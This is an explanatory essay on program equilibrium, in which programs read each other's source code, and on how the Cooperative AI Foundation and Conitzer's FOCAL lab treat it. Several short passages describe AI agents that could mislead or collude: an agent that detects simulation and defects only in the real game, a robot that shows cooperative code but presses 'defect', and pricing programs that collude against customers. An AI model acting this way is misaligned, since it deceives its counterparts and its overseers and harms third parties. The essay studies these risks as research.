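# Where the Cooperative AI Foundation and Conitzer's FOCAL lab place program equilibrium

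## What is program equilibrium, and who are the foundation and the lab?

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Each player submits a computer program to choose an action for them, and every program can read the others' source code before choosing. Selfish players can then cooperate in situations where they wouldn't under the standard theory, even if they meet only once.

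The basic result dates from the 1980s. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld said that game theorists have mostly left it alone, probably because people can't read each other's source code. But AI agents are software, and whoever deploys one can publish its code, so researchers who worry about how AI systems will deal with each other have returned to the idea. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI. It is linked to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), a research group at Carnegie Mellon University under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

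### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Oesterheld's telling, two strangers each face the same choice: take $1, or have $3 go to the other person. Giving the $3 counts as cooperating and taking the $1 as defecting. If Alice and Bob both cooperate, each goes home with $3. If both defect, each has $1. If only one defects, that one leaves with $4 and the other with nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the paper that sets out their research agenda, use the same numbers (Alice's payoff comes first in each cell):

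| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning her best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would rather have 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by defecting.

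Cooperation is easier when the same two people play repeatedly. Alice can then use a strategy like tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. But this only works if there are later rounds in which to punish a betrayal. Some games happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war.

### Programs that read each other

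A program game keeps the payoff table, but the players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. Alice's and Bob's programs each receive the other's source code and output "cooperate" or "defect", and the table then determines each player's payoff. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) formally define program games for any number of players. They also give each program a stream of random numbers, so that it can vary its action, and leave the payoffs undefined if the programs never finish running.

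A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, meaning that neither Alice nor Bob can do better by submitting a different program if the other's program stays the same. The players are still Alice and Bob, and their only choice is which program to submit, which ordinary game theory can handle.

The simplest program that exploits the setup cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. McAfee described it in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Rubinstein gave a version in 1998. Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" in 2004.

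Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this copy-checker. Each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 3. If Bob submits any other program, its text will differ from Alice's, so her copy-checker will defect. Bob will then get 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. He can't get 4 by defecting while Alice's program cooperates, because her program compares the texts before choosing its move. Bob therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does Alice. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to meet again.

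Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since nothing Bob submits will change what Alice's program does, and he does best by defecting too. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach in the original game, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure with everyone else doing their worst to them. This kind of result is called a folk theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The deal is lopsided, but the first player would get only 1 by rejecting it. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't make cooperation the only stable result or guarantee that it is fair.

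A more immediate problem with the copy-checker is that it compares text. If Bob's version has one extra space, the programs no longer match, so both defect and both players get 1, even though any reader would call the programs the same. The same thing happens if Bob writes the rule the other way round, "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players can sometimes agree on an exact text beforehand, but two companies that build complicated systems years apart probably can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that such systems may also need different code because they have different jobs.

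Looser checks on the text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled a programming tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

### Simulating the opponent

A sounder idea is to look at what the other program does. Alice's program could run Bob's program, check whether it cooperates, and copy the result. But if Bob's program does the same, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on, and neither ever produces an answer.

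Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a small fix. His program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action. Conitzer and Oesterheld set ε at 1%.

Suppose both players submit this program. Alice's program draws a random number and, with 1% probability, cooperates immediately without running Bob's program. Otherwise it simulates Bob's program, which makes its own draw with the same odds and either cooperates immediately or simulates Alice's program, and so on. The chance that this chain is still going after *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ. That is already under 1% after 500 runs and shrinks towards zero, so the chain halts with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε = 100 program runs, the original run plus 99 simulations.

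The chain ends only when some run draws its 1% and cooperates. Each run above it copies the action of the run it simulated, so Alice's program always cooperates here, however long the chain was, and so does Bob's. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, where the 1% draw corresponds to cooperating in the first round and each simulation corresponds to looking at the previous round.

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what Bob could get with some other program. Let *p* be the probability that his program cooperates. Alice's program cooperates outright with probability ε, and with the remaining probability, 1 − ε, it copies a simulated run that cooperates with probability *p*. Altogether it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In this payoff table Bob starts from 1, gains 3 whenever Alice's program cooperates, and loses 1 whenever his own does. His average payoff is therefore

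1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) − *p* = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

With ε = 0.01, that comes to 1.03 + 1.97*p*. A program that always defects earns Bob 1.03, one that cooperates half the time earns him 2.015, and one that always cooperates earns him 3. His payoff rises with *p*, so he can't beat 3, and submitting εGroundedFairBot gives him 3. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, and the same holds for any ε below two thirds. A constant defector gains 0.03 over mutual defection, and Alice gets 0.99 when she could have had 1 by defecting, so εGroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable, as tit for tat is.

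The calculation assumes that each run of Bob's program is independent of the others, with fresh random numbers, and that no run can detect whether it is a simulation. With these payoffs, the averages would be the same even if Bob's runs shared their random numbers, but the second assumption is essential. If his program could recognise a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Alice's program would then cooperate every time, so Bob would get 4 and Alice would get nothing. This can't happen in the model, because a simulated run receives the same kind of input as the real one, but a real software agent with access to a clock or a network connection might well have clues that it is being simulated.

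A smaller ε reduces a constant defector's payoff but lengthens the chain of runs. At 0.001, the payoff is only 1.003, but the chain averages 1,000 runs. Filan called this back-and-forth a little wasteful. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer without running every step.

In return, the program still works after changes that break the copy-checker, such as extra spaces or reordered rules, as long as the other program behaves the same way. Cooper and colleagues add that simulation works even on a program whose inner workings are hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. That is its main practical advantage over the programs of Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and of Critch (2019), which cooperate only if they can find a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate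 too.

εGroundedFairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets $3 when it could have had $4 by defecting. Filan found this "pretty sad", but Oesterheld was less sure that it was a mistake. Bob might be choosing at random from a series of programs in which the first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. When Alice's program meets the first one, a later program in the series may be simulating that meeting to decide how to treat her. Defecting for the extra dollar could then lead the later program to defect against her. This argument seems right for opponents designed strategically, but much less persuasive for a program that cooperates for no reason. Oesterheld granted that a robust program able to exploit the second kind would be desirable, and said that the problem is relatively hard to fix.

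### The foundation and the lab

Allan Dafoe and colleagues announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in a comment in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. According to the foundation's founding statement, its initial backing was $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The nonprofit became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page, and later Macroscopic Ventures.

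The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity whose stated mission is to fund research that raises the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. On its website, the foundation describes this as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and acknowledges that the term still needs work. The systems it has in mind include today's best and those of the next 10 to 20 years.

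The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to Conitzer's new lab, FOCAL. When it announced the grant, the foundation also mentioned $3 million given directly to the lab by the foundation's own donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In its grants list, the foundation dates the $500,000 to 2021–2025 and describes the purpose as establishing a lab to work out the decision theory and game theory relevant to cooperation between advanced machine agents. The money also went towards workshops, online seminars and visitors.

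Conitzer wants new theory because designers can make AI agents that are fundamentally unlike human strategists. He wrote on the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Vincent Conitzer* page that this may open new ways out of tragedies like the one in the table above, but that researchers' intuitions about games and decisions start to fail. An agent that shows its source code to its opponent is a good example.

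The foundation and the lab are connected by more than the grant. Dafoe was lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which sorts the skills needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The paper predates the foundation, but Dafoe later became a trustee. Conitzer is listed as an adviser to the foundation, and he and Oesterheld co-authored its 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Jesse Clifton, another trustee, works for Macroscopic Ventures, the donor behind both organisations. Such ties are common in a small field, but if the foundation and the lab both speak well of program equilibrium, that shouldn't count as two independent endorsements.

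Oesterheld published εGroundedFairBot about three years before FOCAL began, and later became the lab's assistant director while he was a doctoral student. He has since finished his doctorate and moved to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to *Caspar Oesterheld*, his profile on the website of the research training programme MATS.

The foundation's board has changed too. An archived 2021 page of the Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. The foundation's website now lists Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield with Clifton, Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind. Graepel was an author of both papers that launched the field (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of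 Trustees*). Hadfield chairs the board. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would become the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026.

It is unclear whether the foundation has renewed FOCAL's grant. No headline on the foundation's blog up to 9 September 2026 announces a renewal, and its July 2025 list of new grants doesn't include one, though four grants from that year were still to come. The foundation did continue some support through its PhD fellowships. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes Emanuel Tewolde, a FOCAL doctoral student whom Conitzer advises.

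## Where did the founding papers of 2020 and 2021 place it?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that launched cooperative AI as a research field, names program equilibrium only once, in a sentence about how well players understand each other. It cites Tennenholtz's 2004 paper a second time under commitment, where the idea arguably fits better.

### Four capabilities

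Dafoe and colleagues use small games to show how cooperation can fail without each of their four cooperative capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

The example for understanding has two researchers choosing between problems C and D. The first prefers C whatever the second chooses, and the second only wants to work on the same problem as the first. If the second knows the first's preference, both choose C and get a payoff of 1 each. If the second wrongly expects the first to choose D and so chooses D too, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. Both do worse because the second didn't know the first's preference, even though their interests don't conflict.

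Knowing the payoffs isn't always enough for cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, and hunting hare always pays 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and a hunter needs to be about 55% sure of the other before the stag is worth the risk. Communication helps because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed has a reason to hunt stag.

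Talk works less well in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other 1.5, and if neither does, both get 0. Each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, and can pretend not to hear the other's announcement. But if one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other does best by swerving, and they avoid the crash.

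Institutions are the rules and norms around a game, such as courts, governments and conventions about which side of the road to drive on. They can support the other three capabilities or change the game itself, for example by repeating it or altering the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that this kind of design is the harder and more important problem.

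### One paper, cited in two places

Dafoe and colleagues name program equilibrium in one sentence of their discussion of understanding other agents' behaviour. They begin by pointing out that even a Nash equilibrium requires some mutual understanding, since each player's strategy has to be a best reply to what the others do. They then describe superrationality and program equilibrium as "more radically cooperative" solution concepts, which require even more understanding. A solution concept is a rule for picking out the outcomes that count as solutions to a game. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that equally rational players should expect to reach the same decision, and should therefore cooperate.

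Superrationality and program equilibrium are a slightly odd pairing. Superrationality requires Alice to give up the usual assumption that her choice has no bearing on Bob's, while program equilibrium keeps that assumption and applies it to the choice of program. Program equilibrium also doesn't necessarily require much understanding, since the copy-checker only compares two texts.

The description fits the programs of Barasz and colleagues and of Critch better, because those programs look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The papers on them are two of the four works cited for program equilibrium. The others are Tennenholtz's paper and, surprisingly, Craig Gentry's 2009 thesis on fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted. The four don't include Oesterheld's paper on εGroundedFairBot, which was two years old by then.

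There is a stronger reason to put program equilibrium under understanding. Dafoe and colleagues write that agents who understand each other's strategies well enough can find and sustain any feasible cooperative equilibrium. But behaviour alone rarely reveals a strategy, they write, because there are too many possible strategies, nobody can observe one directly, and agents may have reasons to misrepresent theirs. Readable source code would let agents observe each other's strategies directly and leave much less room for misrepresentation. Dafoe and colleagues don't make this connection, and go on to discuss how agents might learn about each other's preferences and beliefs.

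Understanding alone can't explain program equilibrium, though. As Dafoe and colleagues say later, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma already have all the relevant information, so more understanding or communication wouldn't help. A program game changes Alice's incentives because Bob's program reads hers before it acts, and hers is then committed to doing what its code says.

The second citation of Tennenholtz does come under commitment. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that agents can commit themselves by handing decisions to a trusted third party or a central authority, and they cite his paper as work on "delegation and mediation". Submitting a program is a kind of delegation, but each player in a program game delegates to a program of their own choosing, and no third party decides anything. The next paragraph, which doesn't cite Tennenholtz, is a closer match. It discusses technologies such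 as smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), which let people delegate conditional commitments to machines without a central authority.

His paper comes up only in these two places in a main text of about 30 pages. Dafoe and colleagues also list ways cooperation between machines may differ from cooperation between people, such as faster communication and closer adherence to the principles of rational choice. The list doesn't include readable code, which would be an obvious addition.

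Their background probably explains some of this. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, and in the introduction Dafoe and colleagues describe themselves as immersed in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They want environments where agents can learn to cooperate and researchers can measure the result. Source code has a less obvious role in that programme, since another agent can learn little about what a trained neural network will do by reading its code.

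### Promises with and without conditions

A commitment problem is an inability to make credible promises or threats. A commitment device solves it either by penalizing backing out or by making it impossible to back out, as an invading general does by burning the boats.

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A unilateral commitment needs only one agent, while a multilateral one takes effect only if several agents consent. An unconditional commitment is to a particular action whatever happens, while a conditional one depends on events or on what others do. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why conditions matter, with these payoffs (Alice's first):

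| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Alice defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Alice makes a binding promise to cooperate no matter what. Bob gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so he defects and she gets −0.5. She would have done better to promise nothing and get 0 from mutual defection.

Now suppose Alice promises to cooperate if and only if Bob does. Bob then gets 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. Cooperating is now his best reply, and it gives Alice 1 as well.

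The second promise is hard to make binding. If Alice and Bob choose at the same time, she can't see his move before making hers. If she chooses after him, she has an incentive to break her word and take the 1.5. Dafoe and colleagues say that such conditional commitments are typically much harder for one agent to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they require a more complex pattern of behaviour. An unconditional commitment may only require an action that is hard to reverse, such as a large firm adopting a technical standard. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitment devices in society are multilateral, like legal contracts.

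Apart from moving first or destroying one's own options, they list four kinds of device:

- **Reputation** serves as collateral, because a trader who cheats today loses business tomorrow.
- **Delegation** puts the decision in someone else's hands.
- **Contracts** rely on a legal system to enforce them.
- **Hardware**, together with cryptography and smart contracts, can carry out a commitment automatically.

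They also suggest that AI research can help work out which strategy is best to commit to, and cite a 2006 paper on this by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. Conitzer's work was therefore cited before his lab existed, though under commitment in general rather than program equilibrium specifically.

In this scheme, a program that reads its opponent's code is a unilateral conditional commitment, because Alice can submit it without anyone's consent and what it does depends on Bob's program.

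### When both players promise

Dafoe and colleagues consider a conditional promise by only one player. If both players make it, Alice will cooperate if and only if Bob does, and vice versa. These promises rule out one player cooperating while the other defects, but the players keep them whether both cooperate or both defect, so they could still end up with either 1 each or 0 each.

The promises are circular because each refers to an action that depends on the other promise. A program game can avoid this circle because the programs' text exists before either of them acts. When two copy-checkers play each other, their texts match, so they always cooperate.

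Dafoe and colleagues give a real example with a similar structure, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, although they use it to show that several unilateral conditional commitments can add up to a multilateral unconditional one. US states that join the compact commit to giving their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states make the same commitment. Membership is public, and no state has to guess what the others will do, because the condition is about their commitments.

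εGroundedFairBot responds to the other program's action, so it might seem to bring the circle back. Its small chance of cooperating outright is what prevents this. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's programs cooperate. If both players submit εGroundedFairBot, then

*a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b* and *b* = ε + (1 − ε)*a*.

When ε = 0, the only requirement is that *a* = *b*, so mutual defection is a solution as well as mutual cooperation. When ε > 0, the only solution is *a* = *b* = 1.

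Code that can read or run other code therefore determines what a given pair of programs will do, but the players can still submit a pair that forms a bad equilibrium.

### Transparency as a form of communication

Players in a program game are completely transparent to each other. Dafoe and colleagues discuss transparency as part of communication, and mostly in relation to data. They are interested in "structured transparency", in which the owner of some information lets others use it for a narrow purpose but otherwise keeps it private. With the right cryptography, for example, researchers could analyse many people's health records without exposing them.

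A company might well refuse to publish the full code of an agent that negotiates on its behalf. With structured transparency, it could prove that the agent will cooperate under certain conditions and keep everything else secret. Dafoe and colleagues don't propose this use, but it might explain why they cite Gentry's thesis next to program equilibrium. The citation could also be a mistake. They cite the thesis again in their discussion of privacy, where it clearly belongs.

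Dafoe and colleagues list trusted hardware, which is built to resist tampering, among the commitment devices, but add that it can also make communication more credible. Their example is tamper-proof sensor recordings from self-driving cars, which could serve as evidence after an accident. In a program game, Bob has to know that the code he reads is the code that will run, and hardware like this could assure him of that.

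### What could go wrong

Better cooperation between some parties can harm others. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to deal with each other, and bidders who collude in auctions. They also cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even when firms never communicate.

Program games could plausibly make this worse. For two competing shops, "cooperating" in a Prisoner's Dilemma can mean keeping prices high, which benefits the shops at their customers' expense. If their pricing programs could read and simulate each other, something like εGroundedFairBot could keep prices high without the shops having to agree on an exact program text.

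Coercion is the other main worry. Understanding people helps in finding their weaknesses, and anyone who can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Promises and threats are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on punishment. Parties to a contract, for instance, accept penalties for breaking it, and the copy-checker similarly defects against anyone who submits a different program.

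Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose, as a baseline hypothesis, that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to be good for welfare overall. They have three arguments for this:

1. Cooperation benefits the people cooperating by definition, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. If many people become better at cooperating, the direct gains will plausibly outweigh the harm. They acknowledge that this depends on the social context.
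2. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this applies best to coercion that merely moves wealth around, but argue that destructive abilities often cancel out too, through deterrence, and give nuclear weapons as an example.
3. Larger cooperative structures seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, from single cells that became multicellular organisms to tribes that became states.

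The second argument matters most for program equilibrium, but it seems weakest for commitment. In Chicken, if only one driver commits to going straight, that driver gets 1.5. If both drivers can commit and both do, they crash and get 0 each. Their powers of commitment haven't cancelled out, since both would have been better off if neither had committed. The historical argument has a different weakness, because a large state can be more effective than its rivals without being good for the people it conquers.

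Dafoe and colleagues also ask which capabilities favour cooperation over coercion. Cheap talk may be one, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. They tentatively suggest that multilateral commitment mechanisms, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. Multilateral mechanisms need each party's consent, and few people would consent to being threatened.

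Program games only partly pass this test. The copy-checker is rather like a contract, because it cooperates only if the other player has submitted the same text. But the rules let each player submit any program without the other's consent, including one that defects unless the other player accepts a lopsided deal.

### The *Nature* comment and Clifton's agenda

The *Nature* comment that announced the foundation in 2021 also made the case for the field to a wider audience. Dafoe and his five co-authors argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a summary from the University of Waterloo, one co-author's university. They called for work on cooperative games, on norms and behaviour, and on social tools that promote cooperation. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin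 Shah of DeepMind described the proposal as a shift away from autonomous systems, which researchers typically develop in non-social environments, towards systems that can promote mutually beneficial joint action. The Waterloo summary covers the comment's aims but not particular mechanisms, so it doesn't show whether the comment discusses program equilibrium.

Eleven months before the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, Clifton (2020) discussed program equilibrium at much greater length in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. This research agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. Its section on credibility has a subsection on open-source game theory, the study of games between agents that can read each other's code. The subsection follows one on the capacity to make commitments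 and includes Tennenholtz's copy-checker written out as an algorithm. Clifton thought that program games might help researchers understand how advanced AIs will interact, but described the field as in its infancy. Most of the work covered two players and a single round, and it was unclear when agents would want to reveal their code or what they could achieve with only partial access to each other's. Reading an agent's code also might not show how it would act. Two robots might show each other programs that output "cooperate", but without a way to verify that the output controls a robot's hand, the robot could still press the button for "defect".

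## Where does Conitzer's lab place it?

In their 2023 research agenda, Conitzer and Oesterheld give program equilibrium its own section, "Cooperation by Reading Each Other's Code". It is the fourth of five routes to cooperation, which they order roughly from methods that make sense for people to ones that seem far-fetched for people but may suit AI.

### Almost aligned agents

Conitzer and Oesterheld use a version of the Traveler's Dilemma to argue that game theory would still be needed even if designers gave every AI agent the right goals. Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about the overall quality. Each agent cares about it too, but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 if they choose the same.

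If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, so 7 and 7 isn't stable. At 6 and 6 each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. Undercutting remains worthwhile until both reach 0, where each gets 2. Neither agent gains by raising its part alone, because the service stays at 0 and that agent loses the bonus. The only equilibrium therefore has quality 0, and Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms would also end up there.

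A bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 is a large misalignment, but with finer steps a tiny bonus does the same damage, because undercutting benefits an agent whenever half the bonus is larger than one step in quality. Conitzer's slides for a talk, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, use a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and a bonus of 22, and quality again falls to 0. The result requires agents that follow the undercutting all the way to 0. Conitzer asks on the slides whether people's cognitive limits protect them from some of these tragedies, and whether AI agents should have similar limits.

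### Five routes to cooperation

Conitzer and Oesterheld first consider repeated games, which they find too brittle to rely on, partly because some games happen only once. Cooperation can also collapse when games do repeat. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, where news of a betrayal travels through a social network, a gradual change in the parameters can suddenly take the network from full cooperation to none.

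The second route is disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and check each other's progress before continuing. Finding out whether a given game allows this is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Cooperation is easier to reach if players can rule out randomised strategies, and code may help with that. In an example from Conitzer's slides, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Red commits to a first line of code, "with probability 40%, cooperate". If Blue refuses to add a similar line, Blue gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. So Blue adds the line, Red adds another, and they continue until both are almost certain to cooperate.

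The third route is for agents that face copies of themselves. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy, it cooperates, since the copy will probably do the same. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action causes, so it defects. The fourth route is code reading, and the fifth is self-locating beliefs, which are an agent's beliefs about which copy it is or whether it is in a simulation. Equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium players settle on when there are several, arises in all five.

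The list is ordered by familiarity, so fourth place doesn't reflect how promising code reading is, but it does mark code reading as a technique for machines. Conitzer's slides make the same division more bluntly. They put repeated games and disarmament among the techniques that also fit humans, and program equilibrium among those that don't. Dafoe and colleagues instead treated it as an extreme case of understanding, a capability that people and machines share. The division isn't sharp, though, because program games can also model people's conditional commitments to each other and institutions that are open to inspection, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

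### Two charitable funds

Conitzer and Oesterheld's example for code reading is deliberately mundane. Two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to give away, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Fund 1 values cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 feels the same about Town 2. If neither cares about the other's town, the payoffs in tens of thousands of units are:

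| | Fund 2: climate | Fund 2: Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1: climate | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Fund 1: Town 1 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both funds end up cleaning streets. If AI systems managed the funds and their code were public, each system could make its donation depend on the other's code. The code might be public because donors demand transparency or because the funds want outsiders to find bugs. The example is useful because nobody publishes the code in order to cooperate. But the copy-checker would probably fail because the two systems' code would differ.

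### Who has to be rational?

Conitzer and Oesterheld's more basic reservation is that the model applies game theory to the designers rather than to the agents. Alice and Bob choose their programs rationally, but the theory doesn't explain how an agent that can read its opponent's code should learn or reason. Predicting the opponent and playing the best reply doesn't work, because the opponent may be predicting the agent too. Moreover, the best reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect. They accept that the designers' perspective may be the appropriate one, since people do design the agents, but they would like a learning system that could discover a program like εGroundedFairBot by itself.

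Citing experiments by Hutter (2020) and others, Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms learn mutual defection in program games, as they do in repeated games. One reason may be that εGroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable, so a learner surrounded by defectors has no incentive to move towards it. Other researchers are working on algorithms that learn better equilibria.

An agent's own point of view matters most when the agent might be in a simulation. In the trust game, player 1 can send player 2 some money, say $10, which triples on the way. Player 2 then has $30 and can return any amount, say $15. Both would gain from that exchange, but player 2 does better by keeping everything. Player 1 expects this, so player 1 sends nothing.

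If the players are AI agents that can simulate each other, player 2 might be a simulation that player 1 is running to see whether it would return any money. In that case it should return $15, or the real player 2 will never receive anything. If it is the real player 2, it would rather keep the $30.

Suppose player 1 always runs one simulation and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $15. Suppose also that player 2 thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated player or the real one, and expects the other to pay. Paying then gains it $15 if it is simulated and loses it $15 if it is real, so it breaks even on average. If player 1 ran two simulations and required both simulated players to pay, player 2 could put its chance of being simulated at two thirds, and it would gain on average by paying.

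There is no agreed way to set these probabilities. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a car whose AI switches on only when the driver makes a serious mistake, and keeps no record of it. Half of drivers are good and make one such mistake, and half are bad and make two. Some philosophers say that when the AI switches on, it should put the chance that the driver is good at 1/2, and others say 1/3. Roughly, 1/2 leads to good decisions when combined with evidential decision theory, and 1/3 does when combined with causal decision theory. An agent whose opponent can run its code therefore needs an answer to this old philosophical puzzle, or at least a probability rule and a decision theory that work together.

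### Paying to simulate

The lab went on to study simpler cases in which only one player can simulate the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe this as program equilibrium where only one program can read the other's code, and must pay to do so. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Alice therefore declines. Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

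Alice and Bobble still can't reach full cooperation. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly otherwise. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, where both previously got nothing. A lower fee wouldn't change how often Alice simulates, but at $1,000 Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists.

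Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes better outcomes possible for both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games it can hurt both, for instance when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. They assume that the simulated player, an AI, either can't tell whether the other player has simulated it or can't react to that.

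They also assume that Alice learns the AI's exact action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets her learn only the probabilities of its actions. In its example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and his robot either earns them $20,000 each or steals the loan. If the robot always cooperates, Bob will be tempted to lower the probability of cooperation to 99%, because Alice will still lend at a 1% risk of theft once she has paid for the simulation. By the same reasoning, he can go down to about 83%, where she only breaks even on the loan. But then she can't recover the $2,000 cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and there is no deal.

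Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has the option of trusting Bob partially, with a smaller profit and a smaller possible loss. Bob then has to make the robot cooperate more than about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to partial trust, which earns him less.

In the basic game, Alice does whatever is best for her after seeing the robot's probabilities, so she can't commit to refusing partial cooperation. In a program game, she could submit a program that refuses anything short of full cooperation, and Bob's best reply would be a robot that always cooperates. To secure full cooperation, Alice needs to be able to commit herself as well as predict the robot's behavior.

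Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, come closer to the agent's perspective. They imagine a device that simulates both agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows them the result before they act. If the device runs only one simulation, agents who have seen it know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect. But the device can also show the simulated agents a simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance each time that it doesn't run one, so any agent might be inside a simulation that others are watching.

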